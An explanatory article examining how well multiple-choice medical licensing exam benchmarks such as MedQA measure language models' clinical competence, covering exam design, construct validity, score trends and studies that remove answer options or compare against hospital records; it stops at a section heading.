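# Medical exams as a test of AI: what multiple-choice questions miss about clinical judgement, ethics and patients

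## What are medical licensing exams, and why is AI graded on them?

A medical licensing exam is a test that people must pass before a state allows them to practise as doctors. Many countries have one, and it usually includes a long written paper of multiple-choice questions. The American version is the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). It has three steps and is sponsored by the Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), according to St. George's University's *Written Examination Format and Item Review*.

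In recent years researchers have put the same kind of question to large language models ("models" for short), AI systems that learn from text and answer in text. The best models now get about 97% right on a well-known set of American exam questions, where a human candidate needs roughly 60% to pass. Whether this means the models are good at medicine depends a good deal on what the questions look like and what examiners designed them to do.

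### Inside a question

The usual format is the single-best-answer question. Here is a short example:

> A 68-year-old woman comes to a clinic with two days of pain and swelling in her left calf. She had a hip replacement three weeks ago. Her pulse, blood pressure and breathing are normal. The left calf measures 4 cm more around than the right and is tender along the deep veins. Which of the following is the most appropriate next test?
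>
> A. X-ray of the lower leg
> B. Compression ultrasound of the leg veins
> C. D-dimer blood test
> D. CT scan of the arteries in the chest

The patient's story is the clinical vignette, a summary in which someone has already picked out the relevant facts. The sentence at the end is the lead-in. The option that earns the mark (here B) is the key, and the wrong options are distractors. A good distractor tempts people. Doctors do order the D-dimer test, option C, for suspected blood clots, and it helps to rule out a clot when one is unlikely. But this woman's recent surgery, swelling and tenderness make a clot likely, and surgery can raise the result by itself. C is therefore a worse choice than B for this patient, which is why the lead-in includes the words "most appropriate".

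Question writers follow fairly strict rules. The Medical College of Wisconsin tells its writers to cover the options and check that a candidate could still answer the question. It also wants the options to be of one kind (all tests, say, or all diagnoses) and about the same length, so that the correct answer doesn't stand out. NBME's *Constructing Written Test Questions For the Basic and Clinical Sciences* (2020) strongly recommends the single-best-answer format over true-false questions. True-false statements must be wholly right or wholly wrong, and few clinical decisions are that clear-cut.

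### Why examiners use the format

*When AI models take the exam* (Ros-Arlanzón, Gutarra-Ávila and colleagues, 2025) says multiple-choice questions have a central place in medical schools because they let examiners sample a curriculum broadly, run the exam efficiently and have a computer mark it reliably.

Asking many questions on a broad range of topics makes a test more reliable, meaning that a candidate would get much the same mark on another version of it. Suppose a candidate knows the answer to 70% of everything an examiner could ask. On a 10-question test, the luck of which questions come up shifts the mark by about 14 percentage points in either direction (one standard deviation, the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 10). With 300 questions, the figure is under 3 points. A few hundred short questions achieve this reliability far more cheaply than a handful of long cases with an examiner in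 the room.

Examiners can also use exam results to check each question. In an example from *Trusting Your Test Results*, a guide to building and revising these exams, 68% of high-scoring candidates and 30% of low-scoring ones chose the right option, so the question separates the two groups well. If weaker candidates do better on a question than stronger ones, the guide recommends revising or replacing it. Wrong options that nobody picks may also need replacing.

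### Where the exam sits in a doctor's training

The written exam is one of several requirements for becoming a doctor. American students take parts of the USMLE during medical school, where they also spend long periods on hospital wards under supervision. They then spend years in residency, treating patients while senior doctors watch and correct them. The Chinese licensing exam, which supplied the questions for *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023), includes both a multiple-choice paper and a clinical skills assessment that simulates diagnosis and treatment.

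*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the USMLE as a check on the baseline knowledge a person needs before being allowed to practise. It compares the exam to the SAT, which is only a proxy for how a student will do in college.

The standard model of clinical competence in medical education is a four-level pyramid that George Miller, an American specialist in the field, proposed in 1990. The bottom level, "knows", is recalling facts. The second, "knows how", is applying those facts to a case on paper. The third, "shows how", is performing in front of an examiner, as candidates do in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), often with actors playing patients. The top level, "does", is what the doctor does at work on an ordinary day.

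The calf question tests the "knows how" level. A candidate has to connect surgery, swelling and tenderness to a likely clot and choose the right scan, but doesn't have to examine anyone. This is reasonable for human candidates, because other people will test them at the upper levels later, on the ward and in residency. A model's exam score comes without those later tests.

### How exam questions became a benchmark

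A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which researchers compare AI systems. The main medical benchmark is MedQA, introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020). It was built from real and mock exam questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan that were free online. The 12,723 American questions are mostly patient vignettes and average about 117 words. Jin and colleagues shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random from each American question, leaving four. They set aside 1,273 of these questions as a test set, and most of the scores people quote come from that set.

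Jin and colleagues presented MedQA as a hard problem for question-answering research. A system had to find the relevant evidence in a large body of text and then reason over several pieces of it. Their best system, which could search 18 medical textbooks, scored 36.7% on the American questions, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The second large set, from India, is *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022), which has about 193,000 questions across 21 subjects. The questions come from mock tests and from the entrance exams that medical graduates sit for postgraduate training, so MedMCQA isn't strictly a licensing exam. They are much shorter than the American vignettes, averaging about 13 words, and many are closer to Miller's "knows". The best system Pal and colleagues tried scored 47%. They compared this with the 90% average of "merit candidates", who are presumably among the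 stronger applicants in a competitive field.

These question sets became popular because they were free, came with answer keys that a computer could mark against, and had human marks for comparison. Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) give a more principled reason in *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*. They argue that boards develop licensing questions to a consistent standard across many areas of medicine, which allows fairer comparisons between models, languages and countries than a handful of cases picked by a researcher. This is a good argument for using the exams to make comparisons, but it doesn't establish whether an exam has construct validity for a model, meaning whether it measures the quality people say it measures.

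Exam-style testing was the most common way to evaluate medical AI in two reviews of the research. Alaa and colleagues looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% relied on public benchmarks made from medical exams, most often MedQA, while the other 40% used real hospital data. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) cites a wider review of 519 studies, in which 44.5% tested medical knowledge, such as with exam questions, and only 5% used data from real patient care. The shares using real data may differ so much because heavily cited papers are unusual.

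### How the scores rose

*Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022) listed 60% as the passing score on MedQA and 87% as the expert score, and researchers still use both as reference marks. The 60% is approximate. According to the USMLE's website, as cited in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), passing requires answering about 60% of questions correctly, and the exact threshold changes from year to year.

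Three recent sources are the most useful. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) collected older results and tested fourteen current models in September 2026. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that October. The *MedQA* leaderboard (2026), from the testing company Vals AI, is a running table of results to which the company no longer adds new models.

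| Date of result | System | MedQA score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Best textbook-search system | 36.7% | Jin and colleagues |
| 2022 | Best fine-tuned system (one with extra training on the task) | 50.3% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| 2022 | Codex | 60.2% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.1% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| April 2026 | o1 (a 2024 model) | 96.5% | Vals AI |
| September 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
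| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.9% | Freyer and colleagues |

Most of the improvement came in about two years. In 2022 the best systems scored around the pass mark, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI had released a model that scored well above the expert figure. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* reports a similar jump on the USMLE self-assessments, which are official practice exams. GPT-4 scored 83% on Step 1 and 85% on Step 2 without any worked examples in the prompt, compared with 50% and 48% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

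The top scores have barely changed since then. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 40 of the 1,273 questions in October 2026, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 41. Both used a low reasoning setting, and GPT-6.1 Sol's answers cost less than a dollar per thousand questions. GPT-6.1 Sol leads o1 by about a third of a percentage point, but the comparison is rough because Vals AI drew its own sample of 2,000 MedQA questions. Vals AI has retired the benchmark as saturated.

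Examiners check whether each question separates strong candidates from weak ones, and a question that everybody gets right can't do that. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that on 52% of the MedQA test questions, all twelve models in their main comparison were correct. Harder question sets still show differences between models. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested GPT-6 Sol on the 915 public cases of DiagnosisArena, a multiple-choice set of complex diagnostic problems, and it scored 82.4%. The benchmark's creators had reported 61.9% for o1 on the full set of 1,113. The gap between these two generations of model is about 20 points, although their MedQA scores are nearly identical.

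MedMCQA is the exception to the pattern of models outscoring experts. In the September 2026 runs, the best model scored 83.8%, about 6 points below the 90% human figure. I would not make too much of this gap, because Nananukul and Kejriwal tested no Anthropic models and only two small medical models from Google, so the strongest systems of the time are missing. Some of the questions also look faulty. All twelve models missed 48 of the 1,000 sampled MedMCQA questions, and typing errors had garbled the options in some of those 48. Leaving out all 48 would raise the best score to about 88%.

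Models also score well on exams from outside the United States. Kasagga and colleagues pooled 120 evaluations published up to June 2025, covering ten exam systems in nine languages, and 13 of the 16 models scored above 60%. Scores were lower on the Chinese and Japanese exams. Instead of public question sets, Ros-Arlanzón and colleagues used final exams that teachers at a Spanish university had written in Spanish for their own courses, with marks deducted for wrong answers. Five models averaged 8.75 out of 10, while students averaged 5.76 across 442 exam results. This is some of the better evidence that models can handle exam questions in general and aren't just repeating a famous set they saw in training.

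### What remains in dispute

There is no serious dispute that the models do very well on these exams, but researchers disagree about what else a high score shows. Kasagga and colleagues describe licensing exams as measuring the "essential medical knowledge, reasoning, and clinical judgment" that practice requires. Alaa and colleagues reply, in effect, that real clinical work bears little resemblance to the exams. One warning sign comes from the exam format itself, since scores fell steeply when Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options.

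The woman with the swollen calf can illustrate the three abilities at issue. The first is clinical judgement. In the exam question, somebody has already asked about her operation, measured her leg and narrowed the next step to four choices. In a clinic, a doctor has to decide what to ask and examine, how worried to be, and what to do if the scan can't happen until tomorrow.

Doctors also have to make ethical decisions. A patient might refuse treatment because a relative bled badly on blood thinners, and the doctor then has to work out whether she understands the risk and how far to press her.

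The last is dealing with the patient herself. She may not mention the hip replacement unless someone asks, because she doesn't connect it with her calf. She may also play down the pain, or go home without understanding that she should call an ambulance if she suddenly becomes breathless.

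## Does an exam score mean the same for a machine as for a doctor?

Examiners cannot observe medical competence directly, so they infer it from the number of right answers. Specialists in testing call an unobservable quality like this a construct. The theory of how to justify the inference goes back to a 1955 paper by the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

In 1989 another American psychologist, Samuel Messick, argued that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score, so that a test on its own is neither valid nor invalid. The same 300 questions might justify the claim that a candidate knows enough to start supervised work, and fail to justify the claim that the candidate will treat patients well. Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, later set the reasoning out as a chain of steps. For a medical exam they run roughly like this:

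1. The mark correctly records how the candidate answered.
2. The mark is close to what the candidate would get on other questions of the same kind.
3. Someone who does well on the questions will do well with patients. Kane's name for this step is extrapolation.
4. The mark is therefore good enough to base a licensing decision on.

Computer marking and long exams take care of the first two steps. The third needs evidence from outside the exam.

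Criterion evidence compares the score with an outside measure of success, such as the survival rate of a doctor's patients. Testers call this predictive validity when the outcome comes after the exam, and concurrent validity when researchers collect both at about the same time.

Content evidence concerns how well an exam covers its subject. An exam entirely about blood clots might happen to pick out good doctors, but it would still be a poor sample of medicine. Alaa and colleagues checked MedQA's coverage by sorting its questions and a large hospital's notes into 15 kinds of clinical task. MedQA leaned towards diagnosis and had too little on treatment. The hospital notes also mentioned far more medical concepts per patient, because vignette writers leave out whatever the question doesn't need.

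Construct evidence, in the narrow sense, is about how scores on one test relate to scores on others. Two tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree more closely than either does with a test of something else (discriminant validity). If medical exam marks correlated more strongly with candidates' reading speed than with their work on the wards, examiners would have reason to think the exam was testing reading. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this idea to AI. Messick treated criterion, content and narrow construct evidence alike as support for construct validity, and most testers now use "construct validity" in that wide sense.

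### What exam scores predict about doctors

Researchers have tested whether human doctors' exam scores predict deaths among their patients. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, published by Norcini, Boulet and colleagues in 2014, examined 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure. The 2,525 doctors in charge had all trained outside the United States and taken Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, the USMLE's written paper on patient care. After the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and for features of the doctor and hospital, each increase of one standard deviation in exam score, about 20 points, was associated with a 4% lower risk of death.

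A larger study followed that also included doctors trained in the United States. According to USMLE (2023), the researchers linked nearly 200,000 Pennsylvania hospital stays to the scores of more than 1,750 family doctors and general internists. Higher scores were associated with fewer deaths and shorter stays.

In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (2025), Abulela, Jurich and colleagues reanalysed those data, allowing for similarities among patients of the same doctor and among doctors in the same hospital. The analysis covered 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. An exam score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 11%. Since 2.7% of the patients died, this is equivalent to roughly 25 deaths per thousand patients instead of 27.

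That is a real difference across a health system, but you can tell very little about any one doctor from an exam score. Differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in mortality, differences between hospitals for 12%, and the exam score alone for about 1%. The researchers did this work within the NBME, which co-sponsors the exam, so they had some interest in the result.

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) may be the best-designed comparison of doctors' exam scores with their patients' outcomes. It covered 455,120 hospital stays and 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who look after hospital inpatients, and compared doctors working in the same hospital. The scores came from the specialist certification exam that American internists take after residency. Within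 seven days, patients of doctors in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die and 9.3% less likely to return to hospital than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. By 30 days, the gap in deaths had shrunk to 3.5% and the gap in readmissions had disappeared.

Gray and colleagues also looked at the ratings supervisors gave the same doctors at the end of residency, and found that they predicted none of the patient outcomes. This suggests that watching a doctor at work is not always more informative than a written exam. But *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that supervisors' ratings of professionalism and communication correlated with what patients later said about the doctors' behaviour. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, a review, describes a family medicine study in which licensing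 scores predicted later exam scores but had no correlation with supervisors' ratings. Exams and supervisors' ratings seem to measure fairly different things.

British evidence is consistent with the American mortality studies. Doctors who do badly in two postgraduate exams are more likely to face professional sanctions later, according to *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*.

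These studies are observational, so they can't show that the knowledge itself saves lives. High scorers may also be more diligent or have had better teachers. A licensing board can mostly ignore this problem, because if the score partly reflects diligence, the board still ends up with diligent doctors.

The problem matters much more with a model. Suppose high-scoring doctors lose fewer patients partly because people who study hard also tend to double-check blood results. A model could get the same score without having that habit. The mortality studies found a link between doctors' scores and their patients' deaths, and whether it also holds for models depends on what causes it.

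### What the exam assumes about the candidate

Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in two groups, such as native and non-native speakers of English. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving human tests to AI, argues that invariance is doubtful even between two models, because developers tune them to different degrees on different data. There are more differences to worry about between a model and a doctor, starting with memory.

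A medical student can't memorise hundreds of thousands of exam questions word for word, so one who does well on a new set of questions probably understands the material. A model with the same mark may understand the material or may have memorised the answers, because it can absorb far more text than any student, possibly including the test questions themselves.

The exam's value may depend less on limited memory than this suggests. ABIM (2025), the board that certifies American internists, reported on an open-book test in which doctors answer up to 30 questions every three months. The study covered more than 4,000 hospitalists and 260,000 hospital stays. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter had 8% lower seven-day mortality than those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter, or 4.1 fewer deaths per thousand stays. Gray and colleagues found about the same relative gap with the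 certification exam. ABIM was assessing its own product, and the hospital stays came from the two years before the test, so this isn't strictly prediction. Still, it suggests that much of what these tests measure is skill in finding and applying facts. If so, a candidate's near-perfect recall doesn't automatically make the test meaningless.

A second assumption is that a student who has one clinical skill usually has the related ones. The exam tests only whether the student can choose the right scan for the woman with the swollen calf, but a student who can do that has almost certainly also examined legs, taken histories and searched through untidy records.

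A model may have one of these skills without the others. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, tested 21 models on a series of clinical scenarios. They found that the models were getting better at diagnosis with full information but still did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing. A single average would hide this gap. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) suggests reporting a model's results separately by stage of reasoning, clinical category and how much information the model had.

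Within the exam format, by contrast, models are quite predictable. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) used answers from 71 models on 11 medical topics to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. These estimates correctly predicted 83.3% of the results held back from the fitting. So Kane's second step, from some questions to others like them, looks fairly sound for machines, but the step from questions to patients is weak.

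The exam also relies on clinical training. Every doctor in the American mortality studies had completed residency or was far enough along to take charge of patients. Candidates who failed the exam are missing from the data, and Abulela and colleagues think this makes the link between scores and deaths look weaker than it is. The data also exclude people who passed but then did no clinical training, who would be the closest human equivalent to a high-scoring model. Nobody knows how much a high score would predict about them.

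### Three assumptions put to the test

Some of what examiners take for granted is easy to test on a machine by changing the questions. In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models using four sets of medical questions, including MedQA. For the five larger models, they selected 100 questions that all five had answered correctly, and for the three smaller ones, questions that all eight had answered correctly. They then altered the questions and counted how often the models still answered correctly.

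The first assumption was that a candidate reaches a correct answer by applying knowledge, not just by memorising it. Wen and colleagues shuffled the options and, in a harder version, added wrong ones until there were 26. The larger models mostly kept their answers, with some losses at 26 options, while the smaller models often changed theirs. They attributed this to memorised answers. But a preference for certain option letters could produce the same pattern, so the result is better evidence of fragility than of memorisation.

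The second was that rewording a question doesn't change the answer. They turned each question into a true-or-false statement about one option, with or without the other options shown. The larger models mostly handled true statements adequately when the other options were shown. Without those options, OpenAI's o1 became much less consistent, although the medical content was the same.

The third was that a candidate can tell when none of the options is right. To test this, the researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the above". All eight models did badly, and they did worse when the phrase appeared in the instructions but not in the list of options. In that version, most models were right less than 40% of the time on questions they had previously answered correctly.

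This last failure would matter in a clinic, where software might offer a doctor a list of likely diagnoses that omits the right one. But Wen and colleagues didn't give the altered questions to human candidates. They expected people to cope well, which is plausible, but they admit that people have exam habits too and might stumble when "None of the above" was added and the correct answer was still there. The experiment also tested only models from 2024 and early 2025. On the other hand, it used only questions the models found easy, which probably made the models look steadier than they were.

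### From MedQA questions to hospital records

Tests with altered questions still don't show whether a model's exam performance extends to real patients. Alaa and colleagues tried to test this directly by checking whether a model that gets a MedQA question right is also right about similar real patients.

They began with the correct answer to each question and classified it as a drug or a diagnosis. They translated it into a standard medical code, then searched the records of a large academic hospital for ten progress notes in which a doctor had listed that drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". This gave every question ten real cases that, in principle, called on the same knowledge. They ran seven models on both and calculated

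α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the MedQA question),

the share of matched cases that a model got right when it had also got the exam question right. If a right answer on the exam guaranteed a right answer on the ward, α would be 1. If the exam answer carried no information at all, α would equal the model's overall accuracy on the hospital cases.

The first three columns of figures below come from Alaa and colleagues, and the last is calculated from them. If m is the MedQA score, r the accuracy on hospital cases, and α the accuracy on those cases after a correct exam answer, then the accuracy after a wrong exam answer is (r − mα) / (1 − m). This assumes that all the figures cover the same questions, and rounding makes the result approximate.

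| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | α | Hospital cases after a wrong exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

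Every model scored lower on the hospital cases than on the exam, and their ranking changed a good deal. Llama 3 was second from the bottom on MedQA but first on the hospital cases, while GPT-4 fell from second to sixth. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the two scores as modest, but the rank correlation across these seven rows is about zero.

They also say that α is barely higher than overall accuracy on hospital cases, and conclude that exam answers don't strongly predict clinical ones. This is right for GPT-4, at 0.29 against 0.28, but it understates the link for most of the other models. Llama 3 was correct on 56% of matched cases after a right exam answer, compared with about 39% after a wrong one. For Orpomed the figures are 38% and about 11%. Some of this difference may only reflect that common diseases are easy to identify in both exam questions and hospital notes.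 Even so, a model's exam answer usually helped somewhat to predict whether it would be right about the matching patients.

The study has weaknesses that make its exact numbers unreliable. The matching is crude, as Alaa and colleagues partly concede. If an exam question asked how to treat the woman's blood clot and the correct answer was a blood thinner, the ten matched notes could easily be about people taking the same drug for an irregular heartbeat, which is a different problem. The notes also record doctors' decisions, which aren't always right. And the models had answer options for the exam questions but not for the hospital cases, so the drop in accuracy reflects both the messy records and the missing options.

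GPT-4's figures are the least reliable. It often gave no answer on the hospital notes, so its score of 0.28 partly reflects how often it responded. Its MedQA score of 0.71 is also well below the 86% that other researchers got from GPT-4, which suggests that the prompts or the selection of questions were unusual. The paper's text ranks GPT-4 first on MedQA, but its table ranks PMY MedLlama first. All seven models tested are now old.

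Alaa and colleagues called the experiment a proof of concept, meant to show that hospitals could validate benchmarks this way without sharing their patients' data. Later papers cite it as conclusive. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) says it demonstrates that high exam scores "do not predict performance on real clinical records", and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) describes it as an empirical demonstration of poor correlation. The experiment covered only seven models in one hospital, with loosely matched cases, so it can't support such a general claim.

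### A correlation of 0.59

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, got a more favourable result by pooling 702 evaluations of 85 models from 168 published studies, each of which had compared at least three models on a medical task. For each task, they measured how closely the models' ranking matched their ranking on MedQA. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.59, higher than for any of the other 14 benchmarks they tried.

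Kim and Yoon call the outside measure "real-world clinical performance", but two thirds of the evaluations were themselves multiple-choice tests. Clinical vignettes made up 39% of the evaluations, quizzes 23% and board exams 16%. To a considerable extent, then, the study shows that models that do well on one medical exam do well on others.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was 0.55 on tasks where people rated the answers, only a little below the 0.60 on multiple-choice tasks. The type of task made more difference:

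| Task | Correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients' questions | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from clinical text | 0.28 | 13 |

MedQA scores correlated most strongly with performance on tasks that resembled exam questions. The correlation was weakest for pulling facts out of clinical text, which doctors routinely do when they read hospital records. These figures are rough, since each task compared only 3.6 models on average and the researchers had to estimate about 42% of the medical benchmark scores from the others.

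Kim and Yoon's data also suggest, though they don't dwell on it, that MedQA may not distinguish medical ability well from general ability. MedQA scores agreed slightly more with general benchmarks (0.87 on average) than with other medical ones (0.81). MedQA's correlation with the clinical results was 0.59, not much higher than that of a set of school-level maths word problems (0.54) or a programming test (0.52). It may have predicted those results mostly because capable models are better at nearly everything, including medicine.

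That would still be useful for choosing a model. But Kim and Yoon's studies ended in January 2025 and covered models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o. When models differ that widely, almost any sensible test puts them in roughly the right order. Today's best models are within a few points of each other on MedQA, so a correlation from the earlier, more varied group is little help in choosing between them.

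### Useful information, weak grounds for a licence

Kim and Yoon's result and Alaa and colleagues' result conflict less than they appear to. An exam score can be informative about a model and still be a bad reason to let it treat patients. Llama 3 was considerably more reliable on hospital cases when it had answered the matching exam question correctly, but it still got 44% of those cases wrong.

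Correlations also show how models rank against each other but leave out how well each one performs. If every model scored 30 percentage points lower with patients than on the exam, the two sets of scores could still have a perfect correlation of 1. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know how often and how badly it will be wrong, and a ranking does not show this.

A score like this is best used as an early filter. Zhang, Jeong and colleagues, in *Position*, a paper on whether clinical AI is ready for use, accept that benchmarks help developers pick out promising models. But they argue that no benchmark can establish readiness, and note that some models with top scores have failed at seemingly related clinical work. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) also treats exam questions as an early signal. A model that fails them probably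 lacks knowledge it would need, but passing is only a first step.

Licensing boards use the exam in much the same way for people, since a candidate who passes must still get through supervised work.

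## How much of a model's score comes from the answer options?

A candidate can reach the right option in at least four ways. In the case of the woman with the swollen calf, a candidate with the relevant knowledge would order a compression ultrasound even if the question had no options. Another might not think of ultrasound but could choose it by elimination, since an X-ray shows bones and a chest CT shows the wrong part of the body. A third might recognise compression ultrasound as the usual test for a clot only after seeing it among the options. A fourth might have seen the question before and remember the answer.

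Test-takers earn the same mark whether they produce the answer unaided, eliminate the wrong options, recognise the right one or remember the question, but a doctor in a clinic isn't given a list of four tests that includes the right one. Testing specialists use the term "cueing" when the options help someone who couldn't have produced the answer unaided, whether by elimination or recognition. Remembering the question is a separate problem. In models it is called contamination, which means that the test questions were in the training data.

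### What blind guessing can explain

The simplest help from options is luck. Suppose a model knows a proportion k of the answers and picks at random on the rest. With four options,

score = k + (1 − k)/4, and therefore k = (4 × score − 1)/3.

A model that knows nothing scores 25%, and one that knows 60% of the answers scores 70%.

Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models the same 2,576 questions with and without the answer options. The questions were the MedQA test set, 1,000 questions from MedMCQA and 303 from MedBullets, a bank of practice cases for the later steps of the USMLE. Without the options, the models had to write an answer. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's text) compared each written answer with the answer key. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, which wasn't one of the models tested.

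| Question set | With options | Without options | k from the guessing formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.0% | 59.3% | 84.0% |
| MedMCQA | 76.3% | 40.7% | 68.4% |
| MedBullets | 78.0% | 49.6% | 70.7% |
| All three | 82.3% | 50.9% | 76.4% |

The average fell by 31.3 points. If the models knew 76.4% of the answers and guessed the rest, lucky guesses would account for only about 6 of those points.

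Luck accounts for a larger share of the score if we start from the free answers. If the models knew only 50.9% of the answers, random guesses on the remaining 49.1% would add about 12 points, for a total of 63%. Their actual score was 19 points higher, so they must have chosen correctly on about 64% of the questions they couldn't answer unaided. Always ruling out two wrong options and guessing between the others would get only 50% of those questions right. Either the options helped the models a great deal, or the models knew more than their score without options showed.

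Every model scored lower without the answer options. GPT-5.6 Luna dropped the least, from 89.8% to 65.9%. Larger models led smaller ones from the same developer by 10.1 percentage points with options and 13.4 without them, which matters to hospitals that want to run a small model on their own computers. But the gap doesn't widen when Nananukul and Kejriwal compare odds instead of percentage points, because the larger models were already close to the maximum score on the multiple-choice version.

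### Questions that need their options

Some exam questions make no sense without the options. One from MedMCQA reads, "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". Many statements about that tooth are true. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options but kept the wording, so a model could write a true statement and still be marked wrong. This may partly explain why MedMCQA had the largest drop in scores.

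In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 reword each question so it could be answered without the options, and dropped the questions it couldn't convert. They kept 1,259 of the 1,273 MedQA questions but only about 3,000 of the 4,183 from MedMCQA. A model judge then tried to match each free-text answer to one of the original options. If nothing matched, a second judge decided whether the answer was still valid.

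Both studies tested GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B, two models that OpenAI released for anyone to download. Their MedQA results are strikingly different:

| Model | Study | With options | Without options | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Nananukul and Kejriwal | 90.6% | 68.2% | 22.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Cocchieri and colleagues | 91.8% | 89.6% | 2.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Nananukul and Kejriwal | 85.3% | 62.0% | 23.3 |
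| GPT-OSS 20B | Cocchieri and colleagues | 85.8% | 83.9% | 1.9 |

The two studies' scores are within about a point of each other when the models are given answer options, but more than 20 points apart when they aren't. So for these models, most of the reported drop depends on how the researchers asked the questions and marked the answers. The conversion kept nearly all the MedQA questions, so discarding unanswerable ones can't explain the gap. The remaining possible explanations are the rewording, the marking and the amount of reasoning the models did.

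The marking differed a lot. Claude Sonnet 5 decided whether an answer matched the key, while the judge in *ReMedQA* saw all four options and looked for the one that fitted. If a model wrote "a scan to look for a clot in the leg", a judge comparing this only with the key, "compression ultrasound of the leg veins", might reject it as too vague, but a judge with the full list would probably accept it because no other option fits.

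The more generous method reintroduces the options during marking. One sign of this is that small models scored higher without options than with them. Llama 3 8B, for example, got 61.4% on MedQA with options and 72.2% without. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that wrong options distract small models, but generous marking seems at least as likely an explanation. Removing the options from MedQA probably lowers the GPT-OSS models' scores by between 2 and 23 points, and these two studies don't provide enough evidence to narrow that range much further.

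Nananukul and Kejriwal hired a veterinarian to review 50 of their judge's verdicts. The veterinarian agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections. This is reassuring, but if one rejection in ten were wrong, there would still be a 7% chance of finding no errors among 25. The veterinarian was also checking answers against the key, and an answer that differs from the key can still be reasonable medicine.

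Model judges can also be more lenient than experts. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026), medical experts and a model judge marked the same 743 free answers. The experts accepted 220 and the judge accepted 270. A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements and found that some answers addressed a different but valid reading of the question, some were less specific than the key, and some contained the right answer plus an unnecessary claim that was wrong. Rubrics, which score an answer on several criteria instead of one key, are partly a response to this kind of problem.

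The models may also have reasoned less when they had no options. Nananukul and Kejriwal report that Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per question with options and about 530 without them, and its score fell by 36.8 points. The comparison is rough because the multiple-choice total also includes questions with long research abstracts, but those can't explain a tenfold difference. Shorter reasoning isn't the whole explanation, though, since Qwen 3.7 Plus only went from about 2,600 tokens to 2,000 and still lost 28.9 points.

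Nananukul and Kejriwal infer that medical training makes a model rely more on the options, because the two largest drops, of 40.0 and 37.6 points, belonged to MedGemma 4B and 27B, Google's medical models. But their MedGemma 4B scored 85.5% on MedQA with options, while a model of the same name scored 65.7% for Cocchieri and colleagues. This discrepancy is much bigger than the one for the GPT-OSS models. Nananukul and Kejriwal accessed MedGemma through a third-party service, and until someone explains the discrepancy, the MedGemma results are weak evidence about medical training.

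The models averaged 59.3% on MedQA without the answer options. That isn't a fail, because the pass mark of about 60% applies to people who can see the options. Nobody gave human candidates the same questions without options, but doctors would presumably lose marks too.

### Taking the right answer off the list

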